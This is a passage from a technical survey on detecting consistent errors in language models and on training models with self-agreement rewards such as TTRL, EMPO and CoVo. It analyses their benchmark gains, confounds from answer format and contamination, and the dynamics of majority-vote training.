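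Rewording the question helped a chat model more than its base model. The test used a score based on the variance of the answers' embeddings, with twelve samples on TriviaQA. Spreading the samples over six wordings raised the score's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for Llama 2 Chat, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model. Post-training had apparently made the answers depend more on the exact wording, and varying the wording recovered some of the lost signal. All three models are old, and these AUROCs cover errors of every kind, so they don't measure how many consistent errors the method exposed.

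Rewording the question shows how the model responds to other inputs, but it still relies on one model. If the model answers "Toronto" to every wording, the argument about Paris and Toronto applies again. Farquhar and colleagues suggest also varying the scenario, as in a cross-examination, but they did not test this.

Li and colleagues change the model instead of the prompt, fine-tuning it on several wordings of each correct answer so that it learns to vary its phrasing. This is meant to keep the meaning the same when the model knows the answer, but bring out different answers when it doesn't. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.705 to 0.749, compared with 0.720 after ordinary fine-tuning. For a Mistral model on the same questions, however, it was 0.710 with varied wordings and 0.749 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit is not reliable. A model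 could also learn to phrase a wrong answer such as "Toronto" in five ways, and semantic entropy would still miss the error.

### Using the raw logits

Before a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it computes a raw score for each, called a logit. The probability of token x is

P(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y))

where z is the logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two candidate tokens, logits of 12 and 8 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and so do logits of 5 and 1. The overall level of the logits is therefore information that no score based on probabilities can use.

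Semantic Energy, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses this level. It clusters the samples by meaning as usual, then computes an uncertainty for each cluster C:

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the tokens in sample i), summed over the samples in C

Here n is the total number of samples. When all samples agree, U is the negative of their average logit, so low logits mean high uncertainty. The idea comes from earlier work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which found that logits tend to be higher for inputs similar to the training data.

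The table shows AUROCs for questions on which all samples fell into one cluster. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

| Model | Chinese factual questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.667 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 0.589 | 0.658 |

These scores are better than chance but too low to rely on for a single answer. Over all questions, including those with several clusters, Semantic Energy improved on semantic entropy by 0.03 to 0.06. Ma and colleagues compared it only with semantic entropy, so it is unclear how much of the gain an ordinary average of token probabilities would provide without raw logits.

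The pretraining loss depends only on probabilities, so it does not constrain the overall level of the logits. Any link between that level and knowledge is a by-product of training and could differ between models. The method is also likely to miss popular misconceptions. If high logits reflect familiar text, a falsehood that appears often in the training data should have high logits too.

### Asking a second model

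Another model brings different training, and it may know the answer or at least make a different mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure disagreement within and between models:

- A = 1 − the average similarity among the model's own answers
- T = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and those of other models
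- E = T − A

If a model always answers "Toronto", A is zero. If the other models answer "Ottawa" and the similarity of the two answers is 0.4, both T and E are 0.6. If the others also answer "Toronto", all three values are zero.

The tests covered five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5 percent of answers with the lowest A, where the model agreed with itself most, wrong answers had clearly higher E than right ones. T was also the better overall score when the total was held at ten samples, either all from one model or two from each of five models. Its AUROC was higher by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

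The gains were small on TruthfulQA, where models are likely to share misconceptions. When the models declined the 20 percent of questions with the highest uncertainty, they got 75 percent of the rest right if uncertainty was measured with A and 73 percent if it was measured with T. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to the variety of valid answers, which makes models disagree even when they are right. Summarisation has the same problem, because two good summaries can differ greatly.

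Tan and colleagues run the first model's answer through the second model, and a classifier trained on graded answers predicts from the second model's hidden states whether the answer is right. They then average this prediction with one from the first model's hidden states, using weights chosen on validation data. On consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83 when the classifiers had been trained on the other question set. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, even a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's prediction, so part of the benefit may come from the second model's greater knowledge.

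A second model can't expose an error that it shares, and estimates of how often this happens differ widely. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

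These results are compatible. The 9.6 percent includes questions that the larger model got right, and it counts a shared error only if that model repeated it in every sample. The 60 percent covers only questions that both models got wrong, and with only three wrong options, their answers often match by chance. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. A stronger checker is thus more likely to know the right answer, but its errors are also more likely to match those of the model it checks.

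A developer's name is therefore a poor guide for choosing a checker. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one by compressing texts from 38 models, since two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. On ten benchmarks, they measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086, still above chance, for those with the least similar. The rate of shared errors barely depended on how much the models' open-ended answers differed in meaning, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

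Disagreement can be used to flag an answer for checking, but a vote among models may not correct it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

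## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Agreement can also serve as a training reward, because measuring it requires no answer key. The model is rewarded for giving its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Even so, several groups reported in 2025 that this training raised accuracy about as much as training on gold labels. The size of these gains depends heavily on the baselines, because some models' low scores before this training had causes other than poor reasoning.

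### The training loop

The loop is the same as in GRPO, except that the rewards come from the group of samples itself:

1. The model draws a group of samples for one question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and clusters them by meaning.
3. Each sample gets a reward based on how many samples share its answer.
4. The program computes advantages from these rewards and updates the model as usual.
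5. The updated model draws the samples for the next questions.

Because of the last step, the votes change along with the model. Earlier self-training methods collected the majority answers once and fine-tuned the model on them, so they couldn't use the better votes of an improved model. The choice of GRPO seems to matter less. Zuo and colleagues got very similar learning curves with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues used majority answers as labels in direct preference optimisation.

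The second step restricts the method to certain tasks. He et al. point out that agreement rewards need a way to extract answers and a rule for comparing them, and many general tasks have no suitable rule. When a task does have one, a model can also write the questions. In R-Zero, one of the systems they list, one model writes problems and another learns to solve them from majority votes. The first model gets the highest reward when the second is about 50 percent confident.

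### Majority-vote and cluster-share rewards

Zuo and colleagues call their method TTRL, for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning. If aᵢ is the answer of sample i and â is the most frequent answer, the reward is

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = â, and 0 otherwise

They drew 64 samples per question for the vote but used only 32 of them for the update, which reduced the cost of training.

EMPO, or Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization, is the method of Zhang and colleagues. It gives each sample its cluster's share of the group:

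rᵢ = (number of samples in the cluster of sample i) / G

The group size G was seven for mathematics and twelve for questions with free-text answers. EMPO also skips questions with very high or very low semantic entropy and drops GRPO's penalty for diverging from a reference model.

Suppose a group of eight samples splits into clusters of 5, 2 and 1. The cluster-share rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, with a mean of 0.469 and a standard deviation of 0.205 over the eight samples. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from majority vote and from a gold label.

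| Reward | Answer given five times | Answer given twice | Answer given once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster share (EMPO) | +0.76 | −1.07 | −1.68 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Gold label, if the first answer is correct | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Gold label, if the second answer is correct | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

When the majority is right, majority vote gives the same rewards as a gold label. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training on the two therefore differs only because of questions where the majority is wrong. If the answer given twice is correct, a gold label would make it much more likely because it is rare. Both agreement rewards make it less likely and the wrong majority answer more likely.

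Cluster-share and majority-vote rewards treat a close runner-up differently. If twelve sampled answers form clusters of 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1, each answer in the second-largest cluster gets a cluster-share reward of 0.33. The group's mean is 0.31, so that answer's advantage is +0.21. Under majority vote it would be −0.85. EMPO therefore pushes the model less strongly toward the winner of a close vote, though it still gives the largest cluster the highest reward.

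### What EMPO's reward maximises

EMPO's name suggests that its reward lowers semantic entropy. Before the division by the standard deviation, it actually raises a slightly different measure of agreement, the sum of squared cluster shares. Let p_c be the model's probability of giving an answer with meaning c. With many samples, an answer with this meaning earns p_c, so the average reward is

Σ p_c × p_c = Σ p_c²

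This is the probability that two independent answers agree. An update treats the rewards as fixed numbers and asks how the probabilities should change. If ∇p_c is the change in p_c per small change in the model's parameters, the update moves the model in the direction

Σ p_c ∇p_c = ½ ∇ Σ p_c²

The direction is therefore the one that raises the sum of squares fastest. For semantic entropy, H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, the corresponding calculation gives

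∇(−H) = Σ (ln p_c + 1) ∇p_c = Σ ln p_c ∇p_c

The "+ 1" disappears because the probabilities sum to one, so their changes add up to zero. To lower Shannon entropy exactly, the reward would therefore have to be ln p_c, the logarithm of the cluster's share. In the group of eight, this reward would give advantages of +0.73, −0.82 and −2.00. Compared with EMPO, it gives a larger penalty to the answer that appears once and a smaller penalty to the answer that appears twice.

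The two goals usually go together, but they can conflict because the two measures rank some splits differently. For example, they rank the splits 8, 1, 1 and 7, 3 in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues say their method approximately minimises entropy, and entropy fell steadily during their training runs. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives questions different weights, so the complete method doesn't follow either measure exactly.

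### Scoring the steps before the answer

TTRL and EMPO ignore how a sample reached its answer. CoVo, a method from a different group, uses the reasoning as well. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, divide each reasoning trajectory into steps and test which answer the model favours after each one. If sᵢ is the question plus the reasoning up to step i, the distance to an answer y is

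d(sᵢ, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ ln P(yⱼ | sᵢ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The distance is small if the model would be likely to give y when forced to answer at that point. CoVo calculates it for every distinct answer in the group and derives two numbers for each sample:

- Consistency is the fraction of points at which the sample's own final answer is the closest.
- Volatility is the position of the last point at which a different answer was closer, as a fraction of the total number of points.

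Suppose a trajectory has five points, numbered 0 to 4. If another answer is closer at points 0 and 1, consistency is 0.6 and volatility is 0.2. If another answer is closer at points 0 and 3, consistency is still 0.6, but volatility rises to 0.6 because the last of these points comes later. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that, on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, correct trajectories settled on their answers early, while incorrect ones fluctuated for longer.

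CoVo treats each sample as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It adds the arrows of the n samples that share an answer and divides the length of the result by n:

r = (1/n) × length of Σ Conᵢ (cos Volᵢ, sin Volᵢ)

Zhang, Yao and colleagues chose this over subtracting volatility from consistency because it is less sensitive to outliers. But an arrow's length doesn't depend on its angle, so volatility affects the reward only when it differs between samples. If the two trajectories above share an answer, their reward is 0.59. If both had a volatility of 0.6, the reward would rise slightly to 0.60, even though the reasoning would be less steady. The reward therefore depends mostly on consistency.

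The reward is an average within a cluster, so a small cluster can earn more than a large one. In the 5, 2, 1 example, the answer given twice would get the highest reward if its trajectories led to it most steadily. But the reward still comes from the model being trained, and a model that favours a misconception from the first step will have high consistency. CoVo adds a "curiosity" bonus for reasoning steps to which the model assigns low probability, to keep its samples varied enough to compare.

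### Gains in mathematics

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on 20,000 questions without answers. For comparison, they trained the same model using GRPO with gold labels. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version solved with greedy decoding.

| Test | Before training | EMPO | GRPO with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.8 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
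| Minerva Math | 15.1 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.7 | 37.3 | 39.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 57.5 |
| Average | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |

EMPO's lead over gold labels comes entirely from AMC 2023, where the difference is three problems out of 40. Without that test, gold labels would be ahead by 0.2 points on average, so the result is better described as a tie. The two methods also tied on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 42.1 percent for EMPO and 42.0 for gold labels. Zhang and colleagues reported somewhat higher 7B averages in the NeurIPS version of the paper, with 33.7 percent before training and 51.6 after EMPO.

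EMPO's training questions were separate from the test questions. TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers, and then measures accuracy on the same questions. This suits a user who has a fixed set of problems to solve, but the measured accuracy is weaker evidence of how the model would do on new problems. TTRL also needs many samples. Over 80 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model draws 5,120 samples per problem for the votes alone. The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after TTRL. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

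| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the gold labels instead, its accuracy rose along nearly the same curve. Training with voted labels on one mathematics benchmark also improved the model's accuracy on the others. A single sample from the trained model was right more often than a vote over 64 samples from the untrained one, even though such votes had supplied the first labels.

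Zuo and colleagues offer one reason why training on poor labels can work. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37 percent of the questions at the start of training, yet 92 percent of the rewards were the same as they would have been with gold labels. Most samples were wrong in different ways, so they differed from the majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0, even when the majority answer was also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

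The 92 percent figure overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose one wrong answer appears twice in a group of eight, and six other answers, one of them correct, appear once each. Five of the eight rewards match the gold label, but only the two samples with the shared wrong answer have a positive advantage. Such lucky matches with the gold label mostly disappear when the errors converge on one answer. In the 5, 2, 1 example, if the answer given twice is correct, only one of the eight rewards matches.

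Wilson and colleagues compared training on gold labels with majority-vote training, starting both from Qwen3-4B-Base and using the same questions at every step. By the end, training on gold labels produced more accurate majority votes on new problems, while majority-vote training mainly made single samples more accurate.

### Other questions and other models

Outside mathematics, training with gold labels worked better than EMPO. Zhang and colleagues trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from fields such as physics and economics, then tested them on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The "five examples" column shows the untrained models' scores with five worked examples in the prompt.

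| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Before training, five examples | EMPO | GRPO with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| 7 billion | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| 14 billion | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

Instruction-tuned Llama models gained less than the Qwen base models. On five mathematics tests, EMPO raised Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 20.8 to 26.3 percent, while training with gold labels raised it to 27.0 percent. EMPO raised the 1-billion-parameter version from 9.6 to 11.0 percent. TTRL raised two Mistral models by 5 to 10 points on MATH-500 but barely changed their scores on AIME, where both started at about 1 percent.

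Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared CoVo, EMPO and TTRL on instruction-tuned models, using separate questions for training and testing. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.0 | 63.6 |
| No training, vote over four samples | 49.6 | 66.2 |
| TTRL | 51.0 | 67.8 |
| EMPO | 51.2 | 67.4 |
| CoVo | 51.2 | 68.2 |
| GRPO with gold labels | 51.8 | 67.4 |

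All the trained versions gained about four or five points. A score near 68 percent on 500 problems has a margin of error of about four points, so these results are too imprecise to rank the methods or to show that looking at the reasoning steps helps.

Zuo and colleagues originally reported that TTRL raised the same Llama model's score on the same benchmark from 43.9 to 61.6 percent, a gain of 17.7 points rather than 4.0. The two tests used different sampling and training settings, but training on the test questions probably accounts for much of the difference.

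### Answer format and other sources of the gain

A test program usually extracts the answer from a fixed place, such as inside a box, so a model can score higher by learning to put its answer there. Agreement rewards also train the model to do this, because a sample whose answer the program can't extract will rarely match the majority.

This can matter a lot on MMLU-Pro, where the smallest untrained model scored 6.8 percent, below the about 10 percent expected from guessing among ten options. Five worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 35.3 percent without any training, more than EMPO did. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model also scored below chance before training, at 15.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues also prompted the models differently here, giving the trained models a chat format with a system instruction and the base models a plain question.

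How EMPO compares with training on gold labels depends on the baseline. On MMLU-Pro, EMPO gave the 7-billion-parameter model 80 percent of the gain from gold-label training when measured from the ordinary prompt (18.0 of 22.4 points), but only 43 percent when measured from the prompt with five examples (3.3 of 7.7 points). The second baseline could be too strict, because the examples may teach the model more than the format. Even by that baseline, EMPO gave the 14-billion-parameter model 90 percent of the gain.

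*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the effect of answer format on the scores of released models trained with gold labels. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, once with public answer-reading programs and once with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer inside or outside a box. With the public programs, training raised the scores of four 7-billion-parameter models by an average of 22.5 points on three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU-Pro. With the second program, the gain was only 4.0 points, so 82 percent of the original gain came from a change of format. In mathematics, both the base and trained models boxed almost every answer that the second program could find, so the format gain was close to zero even when only boxed answers were read.

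Lyu's result makes it unlikely that missing boxes explain most of the mathematics gains, but it doesn't cover responses that never reach an answer. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems, a lower share than at any of the next three levels. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2 percent. A model that does worse on easier problems and writes longer responses to them is probably failing to stop, and many of its responses may have hit the limit. On the hardest level, where failing to stop matters less, accuracy rose from 22.3 to 39.2 percent.

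The prompt can also lower the starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat format made its base models much less accurate. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it already had without that format. Different test settings may also explain why this model started at 46.7 percent on MATH-500 in TTRL's tests and at 64.8 percent on MATH in EMPO's, a gap half the size of TTRL's reported gain.

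Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during its initial training. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model reproduced any problems from a newer benchmark. Wu and colleagues then rewarded Qwen for matching majority answers known to be wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose. A higher score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the votes taught the model which answers were right. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

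Even random rewards can improve a model's performance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. According to the review, the cause is still unsettled. Possible explanations include memorised test problems, a bias in the update rule towards habits the model already has, and the strength of the model. The review includes the third because some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

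*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The result depended sharply on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The rewards carried no information about correctness in either case, so some of the gain in such experiments can come from reinforcing behaviour that the instructions already bring out.

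These effects inflate the absolute gains more than they affect comparisons with gold-label training, because that training also teaches format. In EMPO's comparison, the gold-label version lost half a point of reward for any response without a readable answer.

### Comparing models over many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show whether training has enabled a model to solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

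pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves in 10 percent of its samples has a pass@1 of 0.10 but a pass@64 of 0.999.

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it trained with EMPO and with gold labels, using two sets of mathematics problems. Both trained versions solved clearly more problems when allowed up to 16 or 32 attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base model caught up and sometimes overtook them. The researchers concluded that training mostly helped the model find solutions it could already produce, rather than teaching it new kinds of reasoning. The gold-label version showed the same pattern, so agreement rewards alone can't be the cause.

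Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose the base model solves each of 100 problems 10 percent of the time. If training makes it always solve 50 of them and never solve the other 50, its accuracy rises from 10 to 50 percent. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model would solve nearly all 100, while the trained model would still solve only 50.

The method also needs a model that already gives reasonably consistent answers. When Zhang and colleagues tried EMPO on Llama 3 base models, the answers were too inconsistent and training failed to converge, so they had to start from a version already trained to follow instructions. They think Qwen2.5 base models succeed because their initial training data included question-and-answer pairs written by instruction-tuned models.

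## How agreement rewards change what a model answers

An agreement reward makes a model's most common answer more common, so on a single question it should strengthen a wrong majority answer as readily as a right one. Yet models trained this way also improve on questions outside the training set, even when many of the votes are wrong. Both can happen because the model uses the same weights for every question, so an update made for one question also changes its answers to others.

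### Sharpening on a single question

He and colleagues start from a common training objective, which balances reward against drift from a reference model:

average reward − β × KL(model, reference)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the distribution that maximises this objective. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Under majority vote, r is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer starts with a total probability of p, its new probability p* satisfies

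p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

One idealised update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, this factor is 2.72, so a majority answer with a probability of 0.40 (odds of 0.67) rises to 0.64 (odds of 1.81). If each updated model becomes the reference for the next update, the probability rises to 0.83 and then 0.93.

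This result depends on replacing the reference after every update. With a fixed reference, the best probability would stay at 0.64 however long training lasted. By default, He and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so the idealised process's β has no direct counterpart in most of their experiments.

A real update covers only part of the distance to the optimum. The theorem allows for this but assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance. Under these assumptions, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1. Once it is close to 1, each update multiplies the combined probability of all other answers by a roughly constant factor, which is e^(−1/β), or 0.37 in the example, if each update reaches its optimum. Responses that lead to the majority answer keep the same relative probabilities, so in theory the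 model could still reason in many different ways after its semantic entropy has fallen to zero.

EMPO's cluster-share reward separates close answers less than majority vote does. Two answers with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30 differ in reward by 0.10, so with β = 1 the first idealised update multiplies the odds of the more likely answer over the other by 1.11, compared with 2.72 under majority vote. EMPO's factor grows as the gap in probability widens.

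He and colleagues checked the theorem on four MATH-500 problems, training a model on each one separately with 1,024 samples per update. The majority answers' share of the samples rose from 7 to 15 percent at the start to 98.5 to 99.8 percent after 50 updates, and none of the four majority answers changed. But with 1,024 samples, the majority answer is almost always the model's most probable answer. Their usual training runs drew only eight samples, so a close runner-up could often win the vote.

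### Single-problem runs and wrong votes

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, again one at a time, with 100 passes over each. After training, the model's greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its answer, but whether that answer was correct didn't change.

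The reward in these runs was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, so a response could earn a high reward without matching any other. The result supports the idea that rewarding confidence amplifies existing preferences, but the runs didn't directly test majority voting. The outcome depended mostly on whether the highest-reward sample was usually correct.

Amplifying a wrong answer to one problem could still help with another. He et al. trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. They then tested it on two other problems, the two that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs, and its greedy answers to both became correct. However, this kind of training had already worked on these two problems, so the model was probably close to solving them from the start.

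In a larger experiment that did use majority votes, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40 percent of 64 samples. During training, the vote was right on one or two of the 32 problems at a few early steps and on none after step 100. The model's scores on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions still improved.

They attribute the absence of a collapse to the small training set, which kept the changes to the model local. But this doesn't explain why the model's scores rose. The model may have learned to finish its responses and put the answer in the right place, which would also fit Wu and colleagues' finding that rewarding wrong majority answers raised Qwen's score on MATH-500. The sharpening theorem can't explain the rise, because it treats each question separately and omits how training on one question affects the answers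 to others.

### A race between two close answers

The assumption of a stable majority is least plausible when two answers start almost level. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate which of them wins. They use multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter, so its preferences depend on one logit per option. If each logit could move independently, an update would change the logit of answer a by

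η × (Nₐ / G) × (wₐ − f)

Here η is the step size, Nₐ is the number of samples with answer a, G is the group size, and f is the fraction of the group with the winning answer. The term wₐ is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the others. If eight samples split 5, 2 and 1 among three answers, the answers' logits change by +0.23η, −0.16η and −0.08η.

Another eight samples from the same model might have put the second answer ahead. Its logit would then have risen, making it more likely to win the next vote. Small chance differences in the first few votes therefore grow, while later ones matter less because one answer is already well ahead. In simulations, the lead usually switched for the last time long before either answer became dominant.

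For small steps, the probability that the runner-up wins is

P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > d / (σ√η))

where Z is a standard normal variable and d is the initial gap between the two logits, equal to ln(p₁/p₂). The constant σ measures the noise that the votes contribute over the whole race. Two tied answers each win half the time. A larger gap helps the leader, and so do smaller steps, because the model then draws more groups before its preferences have moved far, and the accidents average out. In one simulated example with η = 0.02, the runner-up won 30 percent of the time. According to the formula, this would fall to about 15 percent with a quarter of the step size, or with twice the gap.

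This law covers the cases that the sharpening theorem leaves out. When the gap is large compared with σ√η, the runner-up almost never wins and the majority is stable, as He and colleagues assume. When the gap is small, chance can overturn the majority, but it does not favour the correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a wrong leader and a correct runner-up on 113 of the 500 questions in the main experiment. A training run could correct any of these by chance, but it could also replace a correct leader with a wrong answer on other questions.

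### How the other answers tilt the race

In a real network, the logits can't move independently because they depend on the same weights. Suppose A and B are the leading answers and C is far behind. C usually loses the vote, so training lowers its logit. If the weights connect C more closely to B than to A, this also lowers B's logit, and A pulls ahead even when it and B get equal numbers of votes. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. They include it by adding a term S to the gap:

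P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > (d + S) / (σ′√η))

S is the total spillover expected over the race, positive if it helps the leader and negative if it helps the runner-up, and σ′ is the noise constant with spillover included. The runner-up can be more likely to win if S is negative and larger in magnitude than d. Calculating S requires the starting logits and a kernel, both of which researchers can measure before training. The kernel is a table that shows how much a training step on one answer's logit moves each of the others.

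Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on three models, with 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro for each. They trained a small set of added weights on one question at a time until one answer letter reached a probability of 95 percent. Before training, they simulated each run 2,000 times with the kernel fixed at its initial values. The table shows Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.25.

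| Model | Simulation | Formula with spillover | Formula without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

For the two smaller models, the formula without spillover predicted the outcome about as well as chance. These scores cover only runs in which either outcome was realistically possible and the two leading letters were expected to stay ahead of the rest. A check before training flagged up to 14 percent of the runs because a third letter might overtake the leading two. In the flagged runs with at least three close letters, a third letter won in 31 to 61 percent of cases.

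The simulations also beat a statistical model based on the initial gap, the largest probability and the entropy, even though Hwang and colleagues fitted that model to the actual outcomes. The simulated probabilities ranked the runs well but were not fully calibrated.

When the model trained on sets of 64 questions, the answer that led at the start won on 68 percent of them, compared with 83 percent without the other questions. A simulation of the whole set predicted 67 percent. Training on the questions together also changed how often the model settled on each answer letter, and the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones.

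All of these tests used one-letter answers without reasoning, and their training left out GRPO's cap on updates and its penalty for drift. It is unknown whether the same law holds for long mathematical solutions, because many trajectories can lead to each answer.

### Why wrong labels can cancel

In ordinary training, each update adds together the gradients from many questions. A question's gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make its rewarded samples more likely. Wilson and colleagues argue that a wrong vote does little damage if the errors from different questions point in unrelated directions.

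They compare the update from majority votes with the one that gold labels would give for the same samples. The difference, which comes only from questions with a wrong majority, has two parts:

G_vote = (1 − b) G_gold + E

E is the part of the vote update perpendicular to the gold update. Shrinkage, b, is the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts much like a smaller step size. Misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold, and it turns the update away from the gold direction. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

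(1 − b) / √((1 − b)² + R²)

After 20 steps of majority-vote training with Qwen3-4B-Base, b was 0.02 and R was 0.24. The cosine was therefore 0.97, an angle of about 14 degrees.

Many wrong votes can cause little misdirection if the errors they introduce point in unrelated directions. The sum of 100 such errors, each of length 1, has a length of only about 10, compared with 100 if they all pointed the same way. Gold gradients partly share a direction, so in large batches their sum grows almost in proportion to the number of questions. The sum of unrelated errors grows only with the square root of that number, so it matters less as the batch gets bigger. A bigger batch can't remove errors that share a direction.

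In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from different questions were about as unrelated to each other as those of a random reward. Among questions where the majority answer was wrong, the average cosine between the errors from two questions was 0.0002, compared with 0.0066 between their gold gradients.

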